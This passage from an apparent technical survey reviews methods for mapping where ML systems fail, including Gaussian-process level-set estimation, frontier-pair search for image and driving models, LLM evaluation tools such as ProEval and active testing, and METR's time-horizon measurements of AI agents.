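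Katz and colleagues also tried threshold bandits, which allocate runs one at a time and can give more of them to doubtful conditions. In their version, the tester keeps a separate tally of passes and failures for each condition. With the contract reader's 95 percent threshold, 58 passes in a row would give 95 percent confidence that a condition is inside the safe region. But results at one condition don't affect the estimates for its neighbours, and the estimated safe region was patchier. They therefore combined the two approaches, sharing results between neighbours while still allocating runs one at a time. On a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the combination was more accurate and more efficient than either approach alone.

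### A runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a Gaussian process to test a neural network that finds runways in pictures from an aircraft's front camera. The network was meant to estimate the aircraft's position during automated landings. Flying every approach would have been slow and sometimes dangerous, so they generated the pictures with the flight simulator X-Plane.

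The tests varied the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. The test setup also specified how likely each condition was in normal operation, with most approaches near 3 degrees and short distances more likely than long ones.

Each round consisted of three tests, each chosen by a different rule. The first test used the condition where the surrogate was least certain, to look for unknown failures. The second used a condition on the estimated boundary between success and failure. The third used a condition drawn at random from the region where the surrogate predicted failure, favouring conditions that the aircraft was likely to meet. The first two rules also favoured likely conditions early on, but less and less as testing continued.

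The boundary rule is based on the surrogate's estimated probability of failure, $f$, which follows a logistic curve. If $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, its slope is

$$\frac{df}{dz} = f(1-f)$$

The slope is greatest at $f = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Testing there makes sense if the system always fails on one side of the boundary and never on the other, because a probability of one half then means that, according to the surrogate, the condition is equally likely to be on either side. But if a system fails at random and has to pass 95 percent of the time, the threshold is at $f = 0.05$, where the slope is only 0.0475. If the contract reader's engineers followed this rule, they would look for contracts that the system misreads half the time. They would need a rule that peaks at their own threshold.

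Moss and colleagues ran 999 tests in 333 rounds, and the detector failed 571 of them, a high number because they were looking for failures. After weighting the results by how often each condition should occur, they estimated the probability of failure at 0.0058, or about one in 170. The estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. Testing 999 conditions drawn at random from normal operation would have produced only about six failures on average.

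Nobody knows the detector's true boundary, so the map's accuracy can't be measured. On three artificial problems with known answers, the surrogate correctly classified 99.8 to 100 percent of the condition space after 999 tests. Evenly spread and random tests did almost as well, with 98.6 to 99.4 percent. The method had a larger advantage in estimating how often failures would occur. On the problem designed to resemble the runway detector, its estimate was off by 0.7 percent, compared with 26 to 58 percent for the alternatives. The team was using the method to supplement the FAA's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

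### When to stop

Gotovos and colleagues' rule is to stop testing once every condition is classified. This may never happen, because a condition whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold stays undecided however often engineers test it. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, found that testers using this rule usually ran out of budget before classifying every condition.

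Their solution is to add a category for conditions too close to call, meaning those within a small distance of the threshold. For each condition $c$, they calculate

$$r(c) = \min\big(P(\text{above}),\; P(\text{below}),\; P(\text{not too close to call})\big)$$

and test next where $r$ is largest. Suppose the contract reader's true pass rate at 100 pages is exactly 95 percent. The probabilities of being above and below will both stay near one half, but as the estimate sharpens, the probability of not being too close to call falls towards zero. The engineers can then leave that length alone.

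Testing stops when the sum of $r$ over all conditions falls below a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.01, there is then at least a 99 percent chance, under the surrogate model, that every condition is in the right category. With 400 conditions, the average $r$ must fall below 0.000025, which helps explain why Ishibashi and colleagues found that the rule tended to stop rather late.

They tried the rule on standard mathematical functions and on measurements from two silicon ingots, where the aim was to map regions too impure for solar cells. The rule stopped testing at about the point where the map was no longer improving. An earlier rule, which stops when the estimated accuracy reaches a target, sometimes stopped too soon.

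How they chose the tests made little difference. No rule clearly beat testing where uncertainty was greatest, a rule that Gotovos and colleagues had found much worse. Together with Letham and colleagues' results, this suggests that no rule is best everywhere and that knowing when to stop can save more tests than choosing the next one more carefully.

### Abrupt edges

All these methods assume that performance at one condition is evidence of performance at nearby conditions. Gotovos and colleagues call estimating level sets from few samples without any assumptions "a hopeless endeavor". A Gaussian process usually assumes that performance changes smoothly as conditions change, but a language model's sensitivity to single words seems to violate this assumption.

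The pass rate can still be smooth, because it averages over many inputs. A Gaussian process surrogate could easily follow the steady declines in *ATLAS* up to 128K tokens, but the cliffs beyond that length would be much harder to fit. It tends to turn a cliff into a slope and put the edge in the wrong place, and its confidence intervals may not reveal the error.

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, October 2026) proposes a method for abrupt edges. The method labels each tested condition as above or below the threshold, without modelling performance itself, and trains a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between the two groups. It chooses new tests by generating many candidates close to the current boundary and spread out along it, then picking a batch that are far from one another and from earlier tests,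 whereas other methods that test near the boundary often return to the same stretch of it.

One of their examples is a simulated ball that rolls over two dips and ends up in one of them. The ball's initial speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls determine which one, and a tiny change in any of them can switch the outcome. They scored the maps by F1, which here reaches 1 only if no condition is on the wrong side of the boundary. A Gaussian process with the straddle rule did well while there were few results, but it never reached 0.97 with 250 simulations. On a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, Gaussian processes never reached 0.95 from any of the starting points tried. Only the new method reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of attempts.

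Betti and colleagues tested only simulators that always give the same answer for the same input. Their approach would need changes for a system that fails at random. If the contract reader's pass rate dropped from 97 percent to 80 at some contract length, most contracts on either side of that length would still pass, and a classifier trained on single results would probably find no boundary. The engineers would first have to label each length by whether its pass rate met the threshold, which could take hundreds of runs per length.

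### Islands of failure

Steering tests towards a known edge can also draw them away from an unknown one. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, tried several rules on an artificial problem in which the region of interest consisted of small, scattered patches covering about 8 percent of the space. The older rules tended to get stuck on the boundary of a patch they had already found. Ngo and colleagues use

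$$\frac{\sigma(c)}{\max\big(\epsilon,\; |\mu(c)-t|\big)}$$

and test where this is largest. Without the small number $\epsilon$, a condition whose estimate happened to equal the threshold would have an infinite score, and the tester would keep returning to it. Larger values of $\epsilon$ spread the tests more widely.

They also tested a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits, looking for the combinations of scaling, rotation and two kinds of shear at which its error stayed below 4 percent. Their method again beat the older rules, but by less, because the good combinations formed a single region. Testers don't know beforehand whether the good combinations will form one region or several.

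Moss and colleagues' artificial problems show how much exploration matters. One had two separate failure regions, and with 90 tests, the boundary rule alone misestimated the failure probability by 94 percent. Testing only where uncertainty was greatest reduced the error to 4.4 percent, and using all three rules together reduced it to 3.6 percent. Betti and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which refines boundaries that the initial tests found but has no clear way to find a separate one.

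The remedy is to reserve some tests for exploring the whole space. It takes about 300 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of landing on an island that covers 1 percent of the space. A single test on the island is enough to reveal it only if the system always fails there. If the contract reader passed 80 percent of the time on the island and 97 percent elsewhere, a single test on the island would probably pass, and a single failure would not stand out from the occasional failures elsewhere.

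### More axes

Steered tests need to cover only the edge, not the whole condition space, but the edge also gets larger with every axis. If ten well-spaced tests trace it adequately with two axes, the same spacing takes $10^9$ tests with ten axes. Fewer tests are enough when the edge is smooth and has a simple shape, but smoothness doesn't help if the edge bends in many directions.

Computing time also limits these methods. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows roughly with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests makes fitting take about eight times as long. Methods that choose from a fixed list of candidate conditions also need a long list to be accurate. For the digit recogniser's four kinds of distortion, even a fairly coarse grid has 23,958 combinations. Ngo and colleagues avoid the list by searching the continuous space directly.

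The successes so far have involved few axes. The runway detector had two, the digit recogniser four, and Letham and colleagues' perception task eight. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and different airports to the runway detector's two, but they haven't shown that the method would still work with about a thousand tests. Engineers with dozens of candidate axes would probably have to pick out the most important few before drawing a map, and they might miss one that matters.

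### Simulators and the real world

A search of this kind may need hundreds or thousands of tests, many of them meant to make the system fail, so testers often run it in a simulator. The resulting map shows where the system fails in the simulator, which may differ from where it fails in reality. X-Plane's runways, for example, may lack the worn paint, glare or wet tarmac that cause errors with a real camera. More simulated tests will locate the edge in the simulator more precisely, but they won't correct for these differences.

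Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative set of safe conditions and comparing the detector's results with those from the simulator. Close agreement would make the rest of the map more believable. However, conditions too dangerous to fly would remain unchecked, and the simulator may be least realistic there. The estimate of 0.0058 also depends on their assumptions about how often each angle and distance occurs. They recommend replacing these assumptions with records of real flights.

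## How is the edge searched for among images, driving scenes and text?

A tester can plot an approach to a runway by its angle and distance, but a picture of a handwritten digit has no such coordinates until someone defines them. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values, which gives 784 axes that mean nothing on their own. A tester who adjusts individual pixels soon finds pictures that a classifier gets wrong, but they look like noisy copies of the originals, unlike anything a person would write with a pen. Such pictures matter for studying deliberate attacks, but to test a classifier for ordinary use, testers need to change inputs in ways that also occur in practice.

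### Frontier pairs

Riccio and Tonella, who introduced frontier pairs, search for the edge by editing a description of the input. Their tool, DeepJanus, converts a picture of a digit into smooth curves, shifts one of the points that define a curve, and redraws the picture. For a self-driving car, the description is a line of points along the middle of a road. DeepJanus moves a point, rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed area, and has the car drive the remaining roads in a simulator.

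The search begins with an input that the system handles correctly and a slightly altered copy of it. It then changes one member of the pair at a time, over many generations, and keeps the pairs that do best on two scores. The first measures closeness to the edge and should be as low as possible:

$$e(x_1)\,e(x_2)$$

Here $e$ is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it doesn't. For a digit, it is the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. For a road, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The product falls towards zero as either member nears the edge. A negative product means that one member passes and the other fails, and DeepJanus scores all such pairs −1.

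The second score should be as high as possible:

$$d(\text{pair},\ \text{nearest saved pair}) - k\,d(x_1, x_2)$$

The first distance rewards pairs that differ from those already found, and the second penalises pairs whose two members are far apart. Riccio and Tonella added the reward for variety after early trials got stuck on a tiny part of the edge. If a new pair closely resembles a saved one, the tool keeps the pair whose members are closer together.

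Riccio and Tonella compared good and bad versions of two systems to see whether the pairs reveal a system's quality. The good digit recogniser was 99.1 percent accurate on ordinary test pictures, and the bad one was 84.3 percent accurate. The bad driving network had learned from a single wavy road, and the good one had also seen 30 more varied roads. For the digits, 20 people recruited online tried to read the pictures that the recognisers had got wrong. For the roads, Riccio and Tonella used an American design rule that sets a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at 15 mph.

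| | Good system | Poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Failing digits that people read correctly | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Failing roads that obeyed the design rule | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |
| Average distance of failing digits from a plain printed digit | 10.60 | 10.33 |
| Average distance of failing roads from a straight road | 57.2 | 55.6 |

The good driver's only failure on a permissible road was on a curve that met the rule by less than five inches. The digit result is less favourable to the good recogniser. People could still read three quarters of the pictures it got wrong, and each of these is a deficiency under Riccio and Tonella's definition. Its failures were harder to read than the poor recogniser's. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers' average confidence in the digits they read correctly was 0.5 for the good recogniser's failures and 1.5 for the poor one's.

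The distances in the last two rows, which Riccio and Tonella call the frontier's radius, differ by only about 3 percent in each case, and for the failing roads the difference could be chance. But when two judges were shown one failing digit from each recogniser, they agreed in 77 of 100 cases that the poor recogniser's digit was easier to read, and in only 4 that the good one's was. The average distance evidently does not capture most of what makes an input hard.

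DLFuzz, an earlier tool that alters pixels, did worse still. Its failing pictures were about equally far from the printed digit for both recognisers, so an edge found by changing pixels couldn't be used to distinguish the 99 percent accurate recogniser from the 84 percent accurate one.

### Scenes and component errors

Sharifi and colleagues look for the hazard boundary, where the failure rate reaches a chosen level, rather than frontier pairs. They estimate that rate from simulations of similar cases, so in practice the boundary is a band whose width depends on how many simulations they run.

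Each of Sharifi and colleagues' test cases has 29 settings. Seven describe the scene, such as the weather and the road's curvature. The other 22 describe two obstacles that the car's vision component reports, including where and when each appears in the camera picture. The researchers invented these reports because they wanted to know which errors would be dangerous regardless of which network made them. A safety monitor built on the results would then still apply after someone retrained the network.

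The MLCSHE method splits the problem between two populations, one of ten scenes and the other of ten sequences of obstacle reports. Neither a scene nor a sequence can be judged alone, so the method simulates combinations of the two and gives each scene or sequence the score of its best combination. The best members of each population, plus a few random ones for variety, become the partners for the next round.

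A combination's score is calculated from the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate around it. The boundary is set at a failure rate of 10 percent, and the score is the distance from 10 percent to the farther end of the interval. A combination with few simulations nearby scores badly because its interval is wide. The table shows how many distinct combinations each method found, on average, in runs of 1,300 simulations.

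| Whole interval within | Random search | Standard genetic search | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points of 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7 points | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 4.5 points | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| 9 points | 0.5 | 67 | 167 |
| 18 points | 19 | 94 | 315 |

The number of simulations in each neighbourhood explains the top rows. Narrowing the interval to 0.9 points either side of 10 percent takes about 4,300 simulations in one neighbourhood, more than three times the whole budget. Narrowing it to 2.7 points takes about 470. The standard genetic search reached 2.7 points because it kept returning to the same few places, while MLCSHE spread its simulations out.

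The bottom row's criterion is too loose, because ten simulations without a failure give an interval from 0 to about 28 percent, which would count as near the boundary even if the place were perfectly safe. The 9-point row is the fairest basis for preferring MLCSHE, which found two and a half times as many combinations there as the genetic search. Precision also required a lot of computing. Each simulation took about five minutes, and the full comparison took more than 1,800 hours.

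### Boundary states on one track

Testers of real cars can't easily build a new road for every test. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) instead uses a fixed simulated track that a lane-keeping network can drive without error, places the car at some point on it, and varies the car's position, speed and direction. A boundary state pair is two starting states that differ by at most 40 cm, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees, where the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds from one but leaves it from the other.

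GenBo, a tool for testing self-driving systems, begins with two easy starting conditions and makes them harder in steps, for example by adding speed or moving the car away from the centre of the lane. It then bisects the sequence of steps to find where the failures begin. The result is a pair of similar starting conditions, one that the car handles and one that it doesn't. In one pair, the car's position and direction were the same, but it stayed on the road at about 24 km/h and not at 27. From 40 attempts per run, GenBo found about 11 pairs for a barely trained network and 6 for the fully trained one. It found one or two even for an autopilot with exact knowledge of the track.

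Biagiola and Tonella call the pairs "inherently flaky", because two starts so close together can swap results when the simulation runs again. They repeated each new pair three times and saved it if the result recurred at least twice. A saved pair then stayed in the analysis if its result recurred even once in ten further repetitions, so in some pairs the network may usually pass from both starts or usually fail from both.

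The pairs were also useful for training. The autopilot drove from the failing starts, and Biagiola and Tonella added its driving to the training data of their two best networks. The average success rate on eight unfamiliar tracks rose from 9 to 33 percent for one network and from 19 to 33 percent for the other. Both still failed completely on some tracks. A retrained network has a new edge, so its old boundary pairs are out of date.

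### World models

Searches can also target ordinary settings that cause unusually large errors. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for world models, which are learned simulators that predict the results of an action. A robot's planning software may use a world model to compare possible moves, so a bad prediction in one situation can lead to a bad choice even if predictions are good on average.

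The main test of BasinLens uses a simulated agent that pushes a block towards a goal. Each input is a set of starting positions that the environment normally accepts. BasinLens gets some of its candidates from a Gaussian process and others by taking the worst inputs found so far and replacing one setting at a time. Each search could try 64 of the 12,016 possible inputs. BasinLens found at least one with an error above a fixed limit in 54.7 percent of runs, compared with 40.6 percent for a Gaussian process alone and 10.9 percent for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the Gaussian process on this measure could be chance, but BasinLens also found worse errors on average, by a statistically significant margin. The figure for random search implies that only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs were over the limit.

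A search that keeps the worst results will partly select inputs that did badly by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore froze the list of inputs and reran them with new random seeds. In a separate, smaller library, 24 selected inputs had an average error of 1.31, only about a tenth above the 1.19 for the environment's default start. The difference was larger when they tested neighbouring inputs. They took the eight worst inputs from another library and moved one setting at a time to the next value on its scale. The average error around those inputs was 1.25, compared with 0.61 around middling inputs and 0.55 around random ones. In this task, at least, the bad inputs lie in regions rather than at isolated points.

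The plain Gaussian process did slightly better than the method when only one kind of setting varied, and random search or a standard rule did best on sequences of moves in Atari games. Replacing one setting at a time seems to help most when the settings are of different kinds and interact.

### What "near" means for text

Text has no lane width or starting position, so testers have to choose what counts as a small change. The problem already exists for ordinary programs. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, look for boundaries by comparing two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and the program's outputs for them:

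$$\frac{d_{\text{out}}\big(P(a),P(b)\big)}{d_{\text{in}}(a,b)}$$

One example from Dobslaw and colleagues is a program that turns a number of bytes into a readable size, such as "2.1 kB" for 2,099. Adding one byte usually leaves the output unchanged, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is zero. The ratio jumps where one more byte changes the unit. The result depends on how both distances are measured. Dobslaw and colleagues mostly compare outputs by length, which is quick but misses any change between two outputs of equal length. For complicated inputs, they suggest measures such as compression distance, under which two texts are close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one.

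For a language model, a large ratio of output change to input change may be what the user wants. "The tenant may end the lease in June" and "The tenant may not end the lease in June" differ by one short word, and a contract reader should treat them differently. A lawyer could also rewrite the first sentence in almost entirely different words without changing its meaning. The contradiction is closer to the original in spelling, but the paraphrase is closer in meaning. Each text in a frontier pair therefore needs a known right answer, and a paraphrase that the model gets wrong is often more informative than an edit that changes the right answer.

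Testers can measure how close texts are in meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. But similar texts aren't always equally difficult. Two arithmetic problems about apples may have almost the same embedding even though one takes two steps to solve and the other takes nine.

### A surrogate built from other models

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, avoid part of this problem by measuring closeness with test results. The team, from Google DeepMind, treats two questions as related if the same models tend to fail both. Given the results of $N$ earlier models, the method uses each question's average failure rate as its first forecast and calculates the covariance of every pair of questions:

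$$\hat\Sigma_{jk} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ij}-\bar y_j)(y_{ik}-\bar y_k)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ failed question $j$ and 0 if it passed. These covariances replace the distance formula in a Gaussian process. The invented example below has four earlier models and a new one that has just failed question A. The forecasts assume a noise variance of 1/12.

| Question | Earlier models that failed | Forecast failure rate before | After |
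|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 50% | tested |
| B | 1 and 2 | 50% | 90% |
| C | 3 and 4 | 50% | 10% |
| D | 1 and 3 | 50% | 50% |
| E | none | 0% | 0% |

The new model looks like models 1 and 2, so it will probably fail B and pass C. But this version of the surrogate can't predict a failing that no earlier model had. Every earlier model passed question E, so E's covariance with every other question is zero, and no result on the other questions can raise the predicted chance that the new model fails E.

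For questions that haven't been tested on any model, ProEval uses embeddings, either unchanged or adjusted by a small network to fit past results. The adjustment doesn't always help. With 1 percent of the questions tested, adjusting the embeddings cut the error in estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate from 13 percentage points to 2 on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge puzzles, but raised the error from 18 to 25 on a set of safety judgements.

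Huang and colleagues use the surrogate for two tasks, one of which is estimating a model's average failure rate. They choose the questions that will most reduce uncertainty about the average, and they can choose a whole batch in advance because the calculation doesn't depend on the answers. When earlier models' results were available, this beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks they tried for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the alternatives to come within 1 percentage point of the true rate, and often needed only one or two.

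A single pass or fail isn't enough to estimate an error rate to within a percentage point, so nearly all the information in such an estimate comes from the earlier models, and the estimate is good only if the new model resembles them. Building the surrogate from dissimilar models could make the estimation error up to 100 times larger. ProEval guards against this by grouping models with similar results and declining to give an estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. When no model had taken the benchmark, the version with unadjusted embeddings beat random sampling on only six of nine sets. The sample count is also more favourable than it would be in real use, since a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the estimate has come within a point of it.

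The method also looks for failures by taking the questions that the surrogate predicts the model will fail and testing the one with the least certain prediction. On StrategyQA, 48 percent of the questions chosen this way were failures, compared with 17 percent of random ones. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 30 and 7 percent respectively.

ProEval can also write new questions. It shows a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, several questions that the target will probably fail and asks for a harder one with the same features. Without an assigned topic, Gemini 3 Pro tends to produce near-copies, so another version also assigns one, favouring topics that have produced failures or that it has seldom tried. Huang and colleagues report that guided writing finds roughly two to five times as many failures as other methods. Their detailed results for mathematics fit this claim, as Gemini 2.5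 Flash failed 21 to 31 percent of guided questions and 7 percent of unguided ones. The advantage was much smaller on StrategyQA, where it failed 26 to 40 percent of guided questions and 30 percent of unguided ones. One guided version therefore found failures less often than unguided writing, although its questions were more varied.

Generated questions have no official answers, so ProEval marks the model under test against the answers of the model that wrote the questions. Four of the researchers checked 80 questions and found that the writer, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered 90 percent correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model under test, made the same mistake, so those failures were not counted. The researchers therefore call the reported failure rates a lower bound. That is reasonable when the model under test is weaker than the writer, but they also tested GPT-5,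 which failed 19 percent of the guided StrategyQA-style questions. If Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on a tenth of all the guided questions and GPT-5 was right on them, about half of GPT-5's apparent failures were Gemini 3 Pro's errors.

### Active testing

Active testing uses a few well-chosen questions to estimate an average, not to find an edge. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a model that needs little compute to predict which questions will produce large errors, and they select those more often. They then weight each result to correct for how likely its question was to be chosen, so the average isn't biased towards hard questions. This typically reduced the estimate's error by 25 to 50 percent compared with random sampling. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one ten times its size.

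Their method was designed for classification. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted it to longer written answers, it did no better than random sampling. The cheap model was sometimes confident where the target was unsure, and the few results from such questions got enormous weights. Liu and colleagues instead sort questions into groups by how much the cheap model's answers vary over ten attempts, and sample at random within each group. Ideally, group $h$ gets a share of the tests proportional to

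$$N_h\,\sigma_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the group and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the target's results. Since nobody knows $\sigma_h$ beforehand, they estimate it from the cheap model. The method needed about 23 percent fewer labelled answers than random sampling for the same accuracy.

If the contract reader's six cells are treated as groups, the formula gives 31 percent of the tests to clean 10-page contracts. The reader passes 99 percent of the time on these, well above the 95 percent threshold, but they make up half of all contracts and so strongly affect the average. A tester looking for the edge would instead leave that cell almost immediately and concentrate on lengths between 50 and 200 pages.

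Both kinds of search are vulnerable to wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues' method did poorly in only one setting, and the cause was a large number of wrong labels in the data. A method that looks for surprising results will find mislabelled questions along with real failures, so someone has to read what it finds.

### Do new models fail where older ones did?

ProEval and active testing both rely on one model's failures being informative about another's. So did the test order that worked well for Wan and Wang, which was based on other models' failures. Biagiola and Tonella measured this most directly. They saved four versions of their driving network at successive stages of training and placed each one in the states where the others had failed. The table shows how often each version stayed on the road.

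| Version driving | Where version 1 failed | Where 2 failed | Where 3 failed | Where 4 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least trained) | – | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | – | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 84% | – | 54% |
| 4 (most trained) | 98% | 75% | 62% | – |

The later versions recovered from nearly all of the first version's failures, so those failures were almost useless for testing them. But the weakest version recovered from only 5 percent of the strongest version's failures. Versions 3 and 4, which were about equally good, each recovered from more than half of the states in which the other had failed. Some of that is probably chance, because these states are close to the edge, where the outcome can vary. Even so, a company that tests a new model only on its predecessor's failures will mostly learn that those failures are fixed, and little about where the new model fails.

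Language models may be more alike in where they fail. Huang and colleagues found clear patterns in the questions that five models failed together. Using one model to forecast a closely related one gave an error below 1 percentage point, but using an unrelated model could give an error above 10 points. Liu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between small and large models' confidence. Earlier models' results therefore seem a good way to decide what to test first, provided that some tests cover questions every earlier model passed.

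### Why a list of failures is not a map

To draw an envelope, a tester needs the pass rate at each condition, including conditions where the system does well. A search for failures doesn't provide these rates. The 48 percent failure rate on questions chosen by ProEval depends as much on how they were chosen as on the model. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for world models. Their method finds valid inputs, meaning ones the environment accepts, but these may be very rare in use. It lists them without estimating the risk anywhere else.

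A single failure can help map the edge if someone works out its cause. Suppose a search finds a lease that the contract reader misreads, and an engineer suspects the handwritten amendment on page 12. The engineer can remove the amendment, add similar ones to other contracts, and measure the pass rate with one amendment, then two, then five. The number of handwritten amendments is now an axis that can be searched with the methods for numerical conditions. This still depends on the engineer's guess, which may be wrong if the lease was also unusually long and its length caused the misreading.

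A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues' library of 12,016 inputs included some over the limit, but 45 percent of BasinLens runs found none of them. A tester who relied on a single run would have wrongly declared the model sound nearly half the time.

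## How does an agent's success fall as tasks get longer?

An agent that fixes software or runs experiments may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. Task length is therefore a natural axis for an agent's performance envelope. Researchers have measured how success varies with task length for dozens of models, but they disagree about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. This matters to people who need a very reliable agent, because they have to infer the task length at which success drops too low from the shape of the curve of success against task length.

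### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It relies on estimates for the rest. Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

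To summarise the results, METR fits the kind of S-shaped curve that perception researchers use, with task length on a logarithmic scale. In terms of human working time $t$, the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is how steeply success falls. This is called a log-logistic curve. When $t = h$, the predicted success rate is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. For any other success rate $p$, the horizon is

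$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task.

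METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks long enough that the model tends to fail them. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

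When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer.

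METR also reports 80 percent horizons, but not 99 percent ones. Measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people reliably on such short tasks. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because at 99 percent only one failure in a hundred is allowed, including failures caused by the tasks themselves.

### How firm are the figures?

Even the 50 percent horizon depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. In March 2026, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this assumed better performance than the model had actually achieved, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it can reach 50 percent at a longer task length. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two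 hours.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Excluding the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

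Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes two minutes. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

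### Tasks of the same length

A 50 percent success rate can be an average of tasks that an agent always solves and tasks that it never does. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of solving each task on each run, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

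Most of these tasks are therefore clearly inside or clearly outside GPT-5's envelope, and their length doesn't determine which, so some other axis must matter. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its November update suggests that judgement may matter too. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

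### Constant hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is the same throughout a task. If it is $\lambda$ per hour of human working time, then the chance $S(t)$ of getting through $t$ hours shrinks by a fraction $\lambda\,dt$ in each short stretch $dt$:

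$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

with $h = \ln 2/\lambda$. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 6.7 percent chance of failing in any given hour, and doubling a task's length squares its chance of success.

This pattern would arise if a task were a long chain of subtasks that all had to succeed, and the agent rarely recovered from mistakes. The chances of success on each subtask would then multiply, just as they do when a score for perfect answers falls faster than a score for their parts.

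Under a constant hazard, the horizon for a success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The table compares this with a log-logistic curve of slope 0.8. Both have a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 15 minutes |
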